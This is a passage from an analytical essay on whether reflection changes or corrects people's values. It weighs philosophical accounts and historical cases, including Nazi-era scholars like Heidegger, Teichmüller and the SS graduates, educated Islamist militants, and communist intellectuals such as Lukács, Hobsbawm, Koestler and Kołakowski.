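Williams could correctly reply that the woman already had a motive, her wish to appreciate music. But at first she listens because she wants to become a music lover, and later because she loves the music. She has acquired a final goal that she didn't have before.

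Aspiration can also lead people towards bad ends. A young man may suspect that there is something noble in total devotion to a party, and work at feeling that devotion until he does. Callard could say that he never grasped a real good, but he might not be able to tell his inkling from the concert-goer's. Her account explains how a change of values can be reasonable from the person's own point of view, but such a change may not be an improvement.

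### Whether the values themselves have changed

Ammann argues that human values are malleable, meaning that they change over a life rather than merely unfold. Her test is whether the person could have developed differently. A child who hates all violence might become a pacifist, or might come to believe that only a strong state can keep the peace and that it must sometimes use force. If the child's experiences could have led to either view, Ammann says, then neither was hidden in the child all along.

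Ammann also argues that because people's minds are limited, they can't have values ready for everything they will meet. Artificial wombs, for instance, might raise questions about parenthood that nobody has yet had to consider. She infers that forming a view about a truly new situation requires a change of values. That may be true of some new situations, but in others people only need to apply the values they already have. Someone who hates cruelty, for example, can condemn a cruel new method of farming as soon as she hears about it.

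A follower of Hume can reply that reflection just makes an older, vaguer goal precise. Ammann gives the example of Clara, who used to think honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and later decided it also ruled out misleading people with true statements. Ammann counts this as a change of values, but a Humean would say that Clara had always wanted not to deceive people and had now worked out what that involved.

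Ammann answers that anyone can explain away a new value by inventing a deeper one. If a man called Garry comes to love poetry, a theorist can always claim that he was really seeking pleasure, but that claim would not have helped predict whether he would come to like jazz. She is right that a goal named only afterwards explains very little. However, some cases that a Humean can easily explain also pass her test. A man who wants to impress his friends might take up chess or the guitar, depending on which club he hears about first. He could have developed differently, but either hobby would have been a means to the same end.

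Rationalists such as Smith, who once expected fully rational people to want the same things, can reply that people who end up with different values haven't finished reflecting. They can also point out that people already agree about a lot. *Convergence and compromise*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people with very different worldviews value health, wealth and autonomy, and that many moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. The essay nevertheless takes this agreement to support only very limited convergence. Health and wealth are useful for almost any final goal, so people can value both and still have very different final goals.

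No single disagreement can refute the rationalist, who can always say that someone stopped reflecting too soon. His view becomes testable if he predicts that differences will shrink as people reflect for longer. The differences in the hospital example grew with longer reflection.

### How to tell the accounts apart

Researchers could give people the same readings and experiences but assign the order at random. They would let everyone finish and revisit all of them, and keep measuring what people wanted. A lasting difference between the groups would then be due to the order. Researchers could also compare people within each group who had begun with different values. They could run the same experiment with different discussion partners instead of different orders. The three accounts predict different results:

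| Account | People with similar values, different orders | People with different values, same order |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection corrects values | The gap closes | The gap closes |
| Reflection serves existing goals | The gap closes | The gap remains |
| Reflection has no fixed direction | The gap remains or grows | The gap may close, remain or grow |

The Humean prediction about different reading orders is less certain if people's goals are vague. Clara might have made her idea of honesty precise in several ways, and the order of her reading might have determined which. Researchers would therefore need to ask people beforehand what they wanted and what they would regard as a betrayal of it. If Clara came to approve of lies she had earlier called a betrayal of honesty, it would be hard to say that she had only made her old goal more precise.

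They would also need to check whether a new aim was still only a means to an old one, for example by seeing whether the man who took up chess kept playing after his friends lost interest.

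## Scholars and scientists who served violent causes

Researchers can't randomly assign people to murderous movements, so the evidence about the worst commitments comes from history. Armstrong opens his defence of the orthogonality thesis with a list of famous scientists and inventors whose characters had little in common, from the humane Darwin to the vindictive Newton. He thinks few scientists have been in a position to do great evil, but he names four who were: Philipp Lenard, Oswald Teichmüller, Shirō Ishii and Ted Kaczynski. He takes the list as a hint that high intelligence has little influence on people's ethics.

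The four men show that a person can be both brilliant and cruel, which hardly anyone denies. To learn about reflection from them, we also need to know whether each man examined the cause he served or was only very good at something else.

### The four men on Armstrong's list

Ishii was a microbiologist and army doctor who ran Unit 731 in Japanese-occupied Manchuria, where his staff infected prisoners with plague and other diseases. He was good at bacteriology and at persuading the army to fund his work. He could do both without asking whether a Japanese victory was worth what he was doing.

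Lenard won the Nobel Prize in physics in 1905 and praised Hitler in print in 1924, when this could do little for his career. He later published a four-volume textbook, *Deutsche Physik*, in which he claimed that science depends on race. So he did put thought into his politics, but he already loathed Einstein and relativity, and the claim about race gave him a reason to reject physics he disliked.

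Teichmüller, one of the most gifted mathematicians of his generation, joined the Nazi Party at eighteen. In November 1933 he led a student boycott of lectures by Edmund Landau, a Jewish professor at Göttingen. When Landau asked for his reasons, Teichmüller granted in a letter that a Jewish teacher could pass on the theorems, but claimed that a calculus course also trains a student's way of thinking, which he thought depended on race. His reasoning is orderly, but he doesn't defend the belief about race on which the whole argument rests.

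Kaczynski, who had taught mathematics at Berkeley, killed three people and injured many more with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. Of the four, he most clearly reflected on his final goal. In a long manifesto he argued that industrial society destroys human freedom, considered whether its collapse would be worth the deaths it would cause, and decided that it would. A court-appointed psychiatrist diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia, which he denied having. His case may therefore be weak evidence of how reflection affects people who are well.

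### Heidegger and the Nazi Party

Martin Heidegger is harder to dismiss as a specialist who never thought about how to live, because his best-known book, *Being and Time* (1927), is about human existence. Freiburg University elected him rector in April 1933, shortly after Hitler came to power, and he joined the Nazi Party on 1 May. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger*, his duties as rector included bringing the university into line with the party's aims. He resigned as rector after a year but remained a party member until the regime fell. Julian Young, a philosopher who defends much of Heidegger's work, still concludes that he acted from conviction rather than opportunism or cowardice.

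Heidegger's private notebooks support this. He began the Black Notebooks in the autumn of 1931 and had filled thirty-four volumes by the early 1970s, according to History News Network. Jewish Review of Books' *National Socialism, World Jewry, and the History of Being* describes him as obsessed in the 1930s and 1940s with Bolshevism, National Socialism and the supposed misdeeds of "World Jewry". He meant the notebooks to be published eventually, so he may have written partly for posterity, but he could not have hoped to win promotion with pages that nobody else was reading.

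The notebooks also show him changing his mind. The Conversation's *Heidegger's notebooks reveal an early blindness to the Nazis' reality* dates his retreat from his early enthusiasm to about 1934 and says that he rejected the Nazi concept of race. He had hoped that the movement would let the German people begin a new era in the history of the West, free of the modern urge to calculate and control everything. He came to think that the Nazis were themselves an extreme product of that urge. He revised his opinion of the party as a means to a new beginning, but he kept hoping for one. He faulted the Nazis for being too modern while they were murdering his former colleagues and students' families. The New York Review of Books describes him as still enthusiastic about the party's ideals after he gave up the rectorate.

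Scholars disagree about whether Heidegger's philosophy led him to his politics. Quillette's *Heidegger's Downfall* (2023) quotes his former student Karl Löwith, who argued in 1946 that one cannot criticise Heidegger's political choice separately from the principles of his philosophy. Emmanuel Faye goes further and claims that Heidegger set out to bring Nazism itself into philosophy. Young, by contrast, thinks that someone could accept any of Heidegger's philosophy and remain a committed liberal democrat. Fried's *The King Is Dead* (2014) explains that the publication of the notebooks revived the dispute because they seemed to connect antisemitism with Heidegger's thought as well as his conduct.

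If Young is right, Heidegger resembles Teichmüller, whose great gift had no bearing on his politics, but if Löwith is right, Heidegger's reflection helped to lead him astray. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article takes a position in between. In the 1930s Heidegger argued that things make sense to human beings only through a people with a common history, soil and blood. The article replies that one can accept that meaning depends on a community without tying it to any nation or ethnic group. This seems correct, and readers such as Sartre and Marcuse took a great deal from Heidegger and ended up on the left. But people often act on bad arguments, and Heidegger could have believed that his philosophy required him to support Hitler even though it didn't.

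He wrote philosophy for forty years after 1933 but never publicly renounced his support for the Nazis, and after the war he repeatedly lied about what he had done. On the rare occasions when he mentioned the Holocaust, he changed the subject from German guilt, for instance by equating the genocide with the Soviet occupation of East Germany. Shame, pride or unchanged conviction could each explain this, and we can't tell which from his silence alone.

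### Frege and Schmitt

Gottlob Frege founded modern logic. In a diary from the spring of 1924, the year before he died, he regretted that Jews had the same political rights as other Germans. He had once thought of himself as a liberal, and he wrote that he had only come to understand antisemitism in recent years. He also saw a difficulty with passing a law against Jews, since officials would need some mark by which to identify a Jew with certainty. In these entries he looked for a precise definition but didn't ask whether there was a good reason for such a law. His values got worse late in life, probably under the influence of Germany's defeat and the inflation that followed, even though he was thinking about politics at the time.

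Carl Schmitt, one of the leading German jurists of the time, looks more like an opportunist. In 1932 he warned that a constitution should not let its enemies take power by legal means. In May 1933 he joined the Nazi Party, which had just taken power that way. When Hitler had dozens of rivals and opponents shot in the summer of 1934, Schmitt published an article defending the killings as a form of justice. The SS newspaper attacked him in 1936 as an insincere latecomer, and he lost his party offices, though not his professorship. But the notebooks he kept after 1945 contain antisemitic remarks that could no longer have helped his career, so he may have been sincerely antisemitic even if he joined the Nazis for advantage. He could certainly reflect on the foundations of politics, and his training let him write learned justifications for whichever side he was on.

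### How many brilliant Nazis to expect

Critics of the view that reflection improves people can add many more names to this list, but a longer list wouldn't help them much. Suppose that being brilliant halved a person's chance of joining the Nazis. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Brilliant people | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the country | 800,000 | 39,200,000 |
| Chance of joining | 8% | 16% |
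| Members | 64,000 | 6,272,000 |
| Chance that a member gets a senior post | 1% | 0.1% |
| Senior members | 640 | 6,272 |

If brilliance had halved the chance of joining the Nazis, to 8 percent, there would still have been 64,000 brilliant Nazis. If it had doubled the chance, to 32 percent, there would have been 256,000. Nobody could tell which was true by reading about Heidegger and Teichmüller, since there would be plenty of men like them in either case.

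In this invented country, brilliant people make up 2 percent of adults and only 1 percent of party members, but about 9 percent of senior members, because the party promotes able people. Someone who studied only the leaders would be misled even further, concluding that intelligence attracted people to Nazism when it had made them less likely to join.

Fame biases the evidence in the same way. Because people expect better of a great philosopher, they remember one who became a Nazi. They forget the mediocre philosophers who also became Nazis, and few people write about a clever chemist who stayed out of politics.

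### Doctorates at Wannsee and in the SS

In January 1942, fifteen senior officials met at a villa on the Wannsee, a lake in Berlin, to discuss the murder of Europe's Jews. The House of the Wannsee Conference's *The Meeting on January 20, 1942* explains that their superiors had already decided on the murder and that the meeting coordinated the work. In *The Participants*, Jasch and Kreutzmüller report that ten of the fifteen had been to university and eight had doctorates, though they add that a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than it is now. Eight had studied law, which was common among senior civil servants. The number of doctorates is roughly what one would expect at any high-level government meeting in Berlin.

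When they joined the party is better evidence of their motives. Four had joined in the 1920s, when the Nazis were a fringe party. Jasch and Kreutzmüller count another five among the opportunists who joined in 1933, once Hitler was in power, and three more joined only after the party reopened its membership in 1937. All of them helped organise the same crime, so long-standing conviction was evidently not required.

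In *Believe and Destroy*, the historian Christian Ingrao follows eighty university graduates who worked for the SD, the intelligence service of the SS. They included lawyers, economists, historians and philosophers. Mieszkowski's review of the book, *The Banality of Intellect* (2013), describes how the men studied German society in the 1930s much as academics would, and wrote a great many memos about it. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, the SS sent them east to lead squads that shot civilians into ditches. A minority never got over their revulsion, but most did the work without obvious psychological harm. Those who stayed longest did not plead illness or family trouble to get away.

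These men also read a great deal that contradicted their beliefs, because their job was to study the writings of Jews, communists, Freemasons and social democrats. Mercier and Sperber would expect opposing arguments to correct a person's reasoning, but the SD's researchers were looking for threats, and they could do that without asking whether the arguments were right.

Ingrao concludes that the eighty educated SS officers he studied embraced Nazism out of fervour more than calculation. Mieszkowski is not convinced. About half the men had been active in the party before they joined the SS, but it isn't clear whether they owed their jobs to their politics. Their superiors investigated only one of the eighty for doubtful beliefs, and a discreet careerist would have avoided investigation as easily as a believer. Because Ingrao selected only educated SS officers, he can describe how such men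 justified themselves but not whether education made anyone more or less likely to become an SS officer.

### Doctors and professors compared with everyone else

Nazi Party membership allows a better comparison, because records survive for most of those who joined. Bosshart, Deter and colleagues (2026) digitised the surviving membership cards for *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism* and put total membership at roughly 11 million by 1945, about one German adult in six. Rates among doctors and academics were much higher. Groß, Westemeier and Bitterich looked up 300 academic dentists for *Der Anteil der NSDAP-Mitglieder unter den zahnärztlichen Hochschullehrern* and collected other historians' estimates. Kiel University has counted the party members among its own professors, and *Historical analysis of the directors of university institutes of pharmacology in Germany* covers a smaller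 group.

| Group | Share in the Nazi Party |
|---|---|
| All German adults | about 17% |
| Physicians | 45% or 49%, depending on who reports the estimate |
| Professors in all of Germany | 40% or two-thirds (rival estimates) |
| Professors at Kiel | 60% |
| Academic dentists | 62% |
| Directors of pharmacology institutes | at least 63% |

The first row is an imperfect comparison because most professors and doctors were men, as were most Nazis. But even if every party member had been a man, only a little over a third of German men would have belonged. The regime had also dismissed many of the academics least likely to join. Grüttner (2022), in *The Expulsion of Academic Teaching Staff from German Universities, 1933–45*, estimates that about a fifth of university staff were dismissed. If a university with 100 professors dismissed 20, and 48 of the remaining 80 joined the party, 60 percent of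 the remaining professors would be members, but only 48 percent of the original 100. Groß and colleagues likewise left out Jewish dentists, whom the party would not have admitted.

These corrections explain only part of the gap, and career advantage probably explains much of the rest. Just before Hitler took power, only about 7 percent of physicians were members, so most of the doctors who ever joined did so once membership had become useful. From 1939, academics at Kiel had to be members to become civil servants. Dismissed colleagues also left vacancies. Academic dentists mostly joined within weeks of Hitler's takeover, and their profession wanted his help against rival practitioners who had learned dentistry as a trade.

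Ambition can't be the whole explanation, though. In late 1932 the party had about 850,000 members, equal to 2 percent of the country's roughly 44 million voters. Physicians were already joining at more than three times that rate while the party was in opposition. Bosshart and colleagues also classified 580 accounts that early party members wrote in 1934 to explain why they had joined. Sixty-three percent gave national renewal as a reason, 53 percent a wish to belong, and 26 percent antisemitism. The writers were competing for a prize, so they had little reason to mention their careers, but many had joined when doing so took some commitment.

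Fear seems to have mattered less for established professors than for younger ones. Wolfgang Heubner in Berlin and Konrad Schübel in Erlangen never joined, and the pharmacology study found that both ran their institutes from 1933 to 1945. A lecturer hoping for his first permanent post in 1939 had much less freedom.

The membership rates count against the strong claim that a university education gave Germans much protection against Nazism. But they don't isolate the effect of intelligence, let alone reflection. Professors had more to gain from joining than bricklayers did, and the professors who thought hardest about the party may have been the ones who stayed out. Party membership also doesn't show what a member wanted.

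### Engineers among violent Islamists

The subject people study might still matter, even if education as such doesn't protect them from extremism. In *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, Gambetta and Hertog (2009) listed 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Of the 284 whose education they could trace, 69 percent had been to university, a far higher share than in the men's home countries. They knew what 178 of the men had studied, and 78 of those, or 44 percent, had studied engineering, compared with about 18 percent of male students in the same countries.

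Gambetta and Hertog considered whether violent Islamist groups had recruited engineers to build bombs, and found no evidence of it. A few specialists make the bombs, and in Hamas, engineers often held management posts with no technical function. Gambetta and Hertog favour a combination of two causes. Engineers in many Muslim countries couldn't find work that matched their status, and engineering attracts people who like order and clear answers. American data fit the second cause. In a 1984 survey, 46 percent of male engineering academics were both religious and conservative, compared with 11 percent in the social sciences. Students showed the same pattern early in their degrees, so their outlook had probably led them to engineering rather than developed in class. This evidence is indirect because it comes from American academics and students, not members of violent groups.

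Students of philosophy and literature spend more time on questions about how to live, but some of them turn to violence too. Left-wing terrorist groups in Germany, Italy and Japan had almost no engineers, and Gambetta and Hertog report in their later book, *Engineers of jihad*, that social science and humanities students were prominent among left-wing extremists. What people study seems to be related to the kind of extremism they choose, as we would expect if they already held their values and then found a movement to match.

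Gambetta and Hertog didn't investigate whether any of these men had examined the cause before joining. *Engineers of Jihad*, Reading Religion's review of their book, criticizes them for avoiding the relation of jihad to Islam, and one would look for signs of such an examination in the religious arguments. Only a minute fraction of all engineers became militants, so nobody could predict from a man's degree that he would turn violent.

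### Educated people who refused

In June 1933 the Prussian ministry of education offered the pharmacologist Otto Krayer a chair in Düsseldorf from which it had just removed a Jewish professor. Krayer turned it down and wrote to the ministry that he considered the exclusion of Jewish scientists an injustice. The ministry barred him from German universities, and he left the country. *The German Pharmacological Society during the Nazi regime (1933–1945) and its resurrection* (Goebels, Wolters and Seifert, 2025) includes a biographical sketch of him. Krayer had as much to gain from silence as Heidegger had from the rectorate, and he gave a moral reason for a decision that lost him his job. But he may have held that view all along, in which case refusing the chair took courage more than reflection.

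Kurt Huber is a better example of someone who changed. He taught philosophy in Munich and joined the Nazi Party in 1940. By early 1943 he was helping the White Rose, a group of students who distributed leaflets against Hitler, and he wrote their last leaflet himself. At his trial he said he had applied Kant's test by asking what would happen if everyone acted on his principle. The court sentenced him to death. He remained a conservative patriot, so perhaps he only saw that the regime was ruining the country he loved. Even so, he examined what he was serving and acted on his conclusion, completing all four steps that Müller and Cannon describe. Like Jane Goodall's decision to give up meat, his case shows that this can happen, but not how often.

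### Arendt on the failure to think

Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, also mentioned Kant at his trial in 1961. Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), was surprised that he could give a roughly correct account of Kant's principle. He said that he had stopped living by it when he took charge of the deportations, and had consoled himself with the thought that he was no longer master of his own deeds. If he was telling the truth, he continued this work even though he knew it conflicted with the principle.

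Arendt thought that Eichmann's defect was an inability to think, especially from anyone else's point of view, and that he was neither a monster nor a fanatic. She didn't think he was stupid. In her 1971 essay *Thinking and Moral Considerations*, she says that highly intelligent people can have the same defect, and asks whether the habit of examining whatever happens might itself keep people from doing evil. Her view is therefore compatible with the presence of people with doctorates in the SS. As Mieszkowski points out, she knew that the heads of the killing squads belonged to an intellectual elite.

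Historians have since questioned Arendt's portrait of Eichmann. Bettina Stangneth studied his notes and taped conversations from his years in hiding in Argentina, where he defended the genocide at length to sympathetic listeners and regretted that it was incomplete. Bosshart and colleagues treat his antisemitism as an open question. But if Stangneth is right, Arendt mistook Eichmann's performance for his real character. Lenard's textbook and Teichmüller's letter are further evidence that some Nazis thought a good deal about their convictions.

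Arendt's defenders can answer that this was not thinking in her sense, because Teichmüller's careful letter to Landau never considered how the boycott looked to Landau. That is a fair criticism of the letter. But if every wrongdoer counts as thoughtless, however much he has reasoned about his cause, then no evidence could count against the claim that thinking prevents wrongdoing. To test the claim, researchers would have to define thinking in advance, for example as stating an opponent's reasons fairly or naming something that would make one leave the party. They could then look for it in letters and diaries written before anyone knew how the writer would behave.

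Heidegger is the hardest case for Arendt. He had been her teacher and lover, and in an essay for his eightieth birthday she praised him for teaching a generation to think. She treated his Nazism as a brief mistake and compared it with Plato's attempt to educate a tyrant in Sicily. His Black Notebooks, which she never saw, make it look neither brief nor accidental. If Heidegger's philosophical work was thinking in her sense, then thinking did not keep him from joining the Nazi Party.

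## Communist intellectuals who stayed and who left

Many communist intellectuals wrote at length about why they joined their party and why they stayed or left, whereas Heidegger never publicly explained his break with the Nazis. Most had wanted a society without poverty or class and saw the party as the way to get one. Someone who left might have stopped wanting that society, or only stopped believing the party would bring it about. One test is whether a better-run party with the same aims could have won him back.

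### Two who stayed

In an essay of December 1918, the Hungarian philosopher György Lukács wrote that he could not share the Bolsheviks' faith that good could come out of evil and that people could lie their way to the truth. By the end of the year he had joined the new Hungarian Communist Party. In *Tactics and Ethics* (1919) he still held that killing was wrong, but he argued that a revolutionary might have to sacrifice his own innocence for the sake of others. Later that year, as a political commissar in the army of Hungary's short-lived communist government, he had deserters shot.

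Lukács apparently wanted an end to class oppression both before and after he joined the Communist Party. He was a gifted philosopher, yet he evidently reflected twice on whether he could do wrong to achieve it and reached opposite answers within weeks. No new fact seems to have changed his mind.

Lukács stayed loyal to communism for half a century. In 1929 he publicly withdrew political proposals that the party had condemned. He later said he had still thought them right, but feared that expulsion would keep him out of the fight against fascism. In 1956 he was a minister in the Hungarian government that Soviet troops overthrew. The victors deported him to Romania for some months, but he still rejoined the party in 1967. Near the end of his life he said the worst socialism was better to live under than the best capitalism. Someone who believed this was unlikely to change sides because of bad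 news about life in a socialist country.

The British historian Eric Hobsbawm became a communist as a schoolboy in Berlin in 1932, when the Nazis were close to power. In 1994 Michael Ignatieff asked him on television whether knowing in 1934 that millions were dying in the Soviet Union would have affected his commitment. Samizdata's *The face of the enemy* (2003), a hostile post on a libertarian blog, reprints a long transcript. Hobsbawm called the question unanswerable, then said, "Probably not." He explained that there was mass murder everywhere and that the chance of a new world would still have been worth backing. In retrospect he thought the sacrifices excessive and barely worthwhile, because the Soviet Union had not been the start of a world revolution. He wasn't sure he would think the same if it had been. When Ignatieff asked whether the loss of fifteen or twenty million people might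 have been justified if the "radiant tomorrow" had actually come about, Hobsbawm said yes.

People often quote this exchange in shortened form. The Jack Miller Center's *Eric Hobsbawm* joins "Probably not" to the later remark about world revolution, which makes Hobsbawm seem to doubt that the deaths could be justified. In the longer transcript, he is saying that knowing about the deaths would probably not have changed his commitment. In the German weekly *Jungle World*, Gebhardt questions whether Hobsbawm's one-word "yes" should discredit his whole work. It shouldn't, but the answer does help to separate his goals from his beliefs. On this evidence, he still thought a better world could be worth millions of lives after he had stopped believing that the Soviet Union would lead to one.

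His reasons for staying had changed, though. Prospect's *A Tory communist* (2002), an interview by Ian Buruma, reports that he stopped devoting his life to world revolution after 1956 and lost hope of Soviet reform when the Prague Spring ended in 1968. He remained a member partly out of pride and loyalty to his own past, partly because he disliked former believers who became fierce anti-communists, and partly because he thought the world needed a counterweight to the United States. By then he was hardly using the party to bring about a revolution, and belonging to it had become valuable to him in itself.

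### Three who left

*The God That Failed* (1949) collects essays by six writers who had lost their faith in communism. Arthur Koestler, a Hungarian-born journalist, had joined the German party at the end of 1931. He travelled through the Soviet Union soon afterwards and saw starving people at railway stations in Ukraine. In his essay he recalls learning to dismiss whatever shocked him as a relic of the past and to welcome whatever he liked as a sign of the future. This motivated reasoning preserved his belief in communism for several years.

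In 1937 Franco's forces captured Koestler in Spain and held him in Seville, where he heard guards take other prisoners to their deaths and expected to be shot himself. He says the experience taught him that human beings can't be treated as units in a sum, and that ends justify means only within narrow limits. Meanwhile, the Soviet police were arresting his friends. In the spring of 1938 he gave a speech in Paris to exiled German writers, many of them communists. The Helen Suzman Foundation's *The God That Failed*, an article about the book of that name, highlights three heretical sentences from the speech. He said that no movement or person is infallible, that it is foolish to persecute a friend who pursues the same aim by another road, and that a harmful truth is better than a useful lie. He resigned from the party soon afterwards, but in his letter he still called the Soviet Union a source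 of hope. He gave up that belief in August 1939, when Stalin made his pact with Hitler.

Much of this is a change of belief about means. Koestler even assumes, when he complains about his persecuted friends, that both sides share an aim. But the lesson he drew from Seville is about what matters for its own sake, and it is the point on which he and Hobsbawm differ most clearly. He later acted in keeping with it, helping to lead the British campaign against hanging in the 1950s. A follower of Hume could say that Koestler had always pitied the condemned and had only suppressed the feeling. Either way, Koestler credits the change to months in a cell rather than to an argument, although he had plenty of time to think there.

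Ignazio Silone, an Italian novelist, helped found his country's Communist Party in 1921. He began to have doubts at meetings in Moscow. At one, a Russian official proposed that British communists should promise to obey their trade unions and then do the opposite. An English delegate objected that this would be a lie, and the others burst out laughing. In 1927 the leaders of the Communist International asked Silone to condemn a document by Trotsky that he had not been allowed to read, and he refused. He stayed in the party for several more years, partly because Mussolini was imprisoning his comrades. Silone later wrote that he left in 1931 to continue the struggle alone as a writer and "an independent socialist".

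*Commonplace Book #334* (Fea, 2025) quotes Silone as calling his faith in socialism "more alive than ever". He says it had returned to what it was when he first rebelled, including a need for brotherhood and a belief that people matter more than economic systems. In 1941 he agreed to help the socialist underground. His final goal therefore seems to have stayed the same, and he left the party because it no longer served that goal.

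The Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski took much longer to leave. He joined the party as a young man after the war, and later said that he had seen communism as an answer to the nationalism and antisemitism he had known in Poland. A visit to Moscow in 1950 appalled him. In 1956, when Poland's rulers briefly allowed more criticism, he wrote a list of things that socialism is not, including a society in which a man who has committed no crime sits at home waiting for the police. The censors banned the list. He stayed in the party for another ten years, hoping for reform, until it expelled him for a speech on how little had changed since 1956. In 1968 the government took away his university post and he went abroad.

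At first Kołakowski, like Silone, judged the party by socialist standards, but later he reconsidered the goal itself. In the 1970s he argued that Marx had wanted a society with no deep conflicts of interest, and that rulers could only try to create one by force. His three-volume *Main Currents of Marxism* calls Marxism the greatest fantasy of the twentieth century. After that, a better-run party could not have won him back. But he may have valued a society without conflict only because he thought people would be free in it, in which case he gave up a means to freedom that could not work. In the 1980s he still praised social democrats for trying to reduce avoidable suffering little by little.

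The historian E. P. Thompson, who left the British party in 1956 and remained on the left, wrote Kołakowski an open letter in 1973 complaining that he had abandoned their common cause. Kołakowski's reply was scathing. Both men had rebelled against the same party line in the same year, but they ended up far apart politically. Sassoon notes in *Eric Hobsbawm 1917–2012* that the French historians Annie Kriegel and François Furet moved to the right after quitting. We can't attribute these differences to reflection alone, because Kołakowski had lived under a communist government and Thompson had not.

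*The Ex-Communist's Conscience* (Deutscher, 1950), a hostile review of *The God That Failed*, offers another explanation for why leavers' views change so much. Deutscher says that nearly all of them first broke with the party to save the communist ideal from the bureaucrats. Later they turned against the ideal itself, and often came to defend the capitalism they had once hated. Deutscher, a Marxist whom the Polish party had expelled, thought emotion drove this second change and that the leavers' search for the root of the evil was often lazy. That is unfair to Kołakowski, who wrote three volumes on the subject, but the order of events fits both him and Koestler well. If it is typical, people often leave to protect a goal and reconsider the goal only after leaving, when they have new friends and less to lose.

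### Making peace with doctrine

Czesław Miłosz, a Polish poet, served the communist government as a diplomat until he defected in 1951. In *The Captive Mind* (1953), he asked how writers he knew had come to accept a doctrine that many of them had once found absurd. Fear and privilege mattered, but he thought the writers also wanted relief from feeling useless and alone. He compared the doctrine to a pill in a Polish novel. People who swallow the pill become calm, and questions that used to torment them no longer seem important. The doctrine calmed writers by giving each of them a place in history and a sense of certainty about how history would turn out.

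Others conformed only outwardly. Miłosz called this Ketman, a term he found in a French account of Persia, where people with forbidden beliefs hid them from the authorities and took pride in the deception. A Polish scientist might praise Soviet biology at meetings so that he could do honest research in his laboratory. He may have reflected on his aims and revised them without anyone being able to tell. But Miłosz warned that someone who plays a part for years can stop being able to tell the part from himself. He might then come to believe what he had only pretended to believe, without any further reflection.

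Miłosz did not think he had reasoned his way out. He compared himself to a man who convinces himself by logic that swallowing live frogs is good for his health, but whose stomach rebels after two. *The Choice of Comrades* (Silone, 1955) describes both joining and leaving in much the same way. Silone and his friends stopped going to Mass because the people there bored them and they felt drawn to the landless peasants standing outside the church, not because they had found a flaw in Catholic teaching. They learned their ideology afterwards, at the party's schools. "Before choosing we are, unknown to ourselves, chosen," he wrote, and he thought people left in the same way. He had found no exceptions in the biographies he had read, but Kołakowski, who spent years arguing with the doctrine, is at least a partial exception.

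In *Political Pilgrims* (1981), the sociologist Paul Hollander described Western intellectuals who visited the Soviet Union, and later China and Cuba, and came home full of praise. He attributed their enthusiasm mainly to estrangement from their own societies. They wanted a community with a shared purpose, were ready to believe that one existed somewhere, and knew little about the countries they visited. Their hosts flattered them and chose what to show them. When one country disappointed them, some transferred their hopes to another, which suggests that they had kept the goal and replaced the means.

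The French novelist André Gide, another contributor to *The God That Failed*, received this treatment in 1936. According to the Dublin Review of Books' *Righteous Renegade*, crowds at each station greeted him with identical banners, which he later discovered were travelling in his own train's baggage van. He went home and published a critical book. So flattery didn't always work. Because Hollander chose to study admirers, his book can't show how many visitors reacted as Gide did.

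### The British party in 1956

In February 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes in a secret speech, which Western newspapers published in June. In November Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising. The British Communist Party's own figures show what its members did:

| Date | Members |
|---|---|
| February 1956 | 33,381 |
| June 1956 | 34,117 |
| February 1957 | 26,742 |
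| February 1958 | 24,670 |
| February 1959 | 25,313 |

Membership fell by a fifth in the first year and by 26 percent in two. Thousands left within months of each other, so events clearly mattered. If people had left whenever their private thinking reached a conclusion, one would expect the departures to be spread more evenly. But an event can also prompt people to act on doubts they have had for years, and it can make leaving easier, because a member whose friends are all resigning no longer has to choose between them and his conscience.

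Some of the people no longer counted as members may not have decided to leave. *History CP early 50s early 60s* (2010) reports that local branches were enforcing the rule that members must pay their dues, and that part of the fall in membership came from people who had stopped taking part long before. Those who left included many full-time union officials, according to Workers' Liberty's *A bad year for Stalinists* (2017), although party leaders claimed they were all intellectuals. Without knowing how many intellectuals and workers the party had to begin with, we can't say which group was more likely to leave.

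Most members stayed. *Communists in Britain* (Press, 1956), a newspaper report from that November, said observers doubted that the party would have more than 20,000 paid-up members by the end of the year, but it still had nearly 27,000 the following February. By 1964, membership had passed its level before the crisis (Townshend, *Communist Party in Decline 1964 to 1970*, 1973). Many of those members must have been new recruits, who joined knowing what had happened in Hungary. Peter Fryer, the party newspaper's correspondent in Budapest, was horrified by what he saw there but at first hoped to argue his case from inside the party.

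### What the memoirs leave out

People who left the party with a dramatic story were the most likely to write about it, and those who just stopped paying their dues rarely did. *The God That Failed* therefore probably makes leaving look more deliberate than it usually was.

Memoirists also reconstruct their motives in hindsight. Deutscher quotes Koestler's admission that he had tried to recapture his mood as a party member and failed, because irony, anger and shame kept intruding. Koestler's own accounts differ on when he knew he was no longer a communist. In his 1949 essay, he left prison without yet realising it. In the later memoir, reviewed in Time's *Out of the Labyrinth*, he whispers to a warder in Seville that he is no longer a red. The two accounts can't both be quite right, and the difference matters because in the second he had knowingly changed his mind a year before he resigned.

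Silone may have left out far more. In the 1990s the historians Dario Biocca and Mauro Canali presented documents suggesting that he had informed for the Italian police from 1919 to 1930. Foot, in *The Secret Life of Ignazio Silone*, finds the evidence overwhelming, while the London Review of Books' *Who was Silvestri* asks whether the informer code-named Silvestri was Silone. The central document is a 1930 letter to a police official. According to the London Review of Books' *Bitter Spring*, its writer is in despair, has returned to Christianity and badly wants to escape his double life. If Silone wrote it, he had a reason to leave politics that his essay omits, and the scenes in Moscow may explain his departure less fully than he claimed.

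Kołakowski's banned list of 1956 is better evidence than any of these memoirs because he wrote it while he was still a party member. In it, he was already condemning police terror by the standards of the socialism he had joined the party to build.

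## Intelligence, education and values in large samples

Researchers can study how intelligence relates to values in general by giving the same intelligence tests and questionnaires to thousands of ordinary people. Memoirs of communists and biographies of Nazis can't show this, because they cover people chosen for their politics. Researchers usually find that people who score higher on the tests hold more socially liberal views. It is harder to say why, because these people also tend to stay in education longer, do different jobs and come from different family backgrounds.

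### British children at ten and thirty

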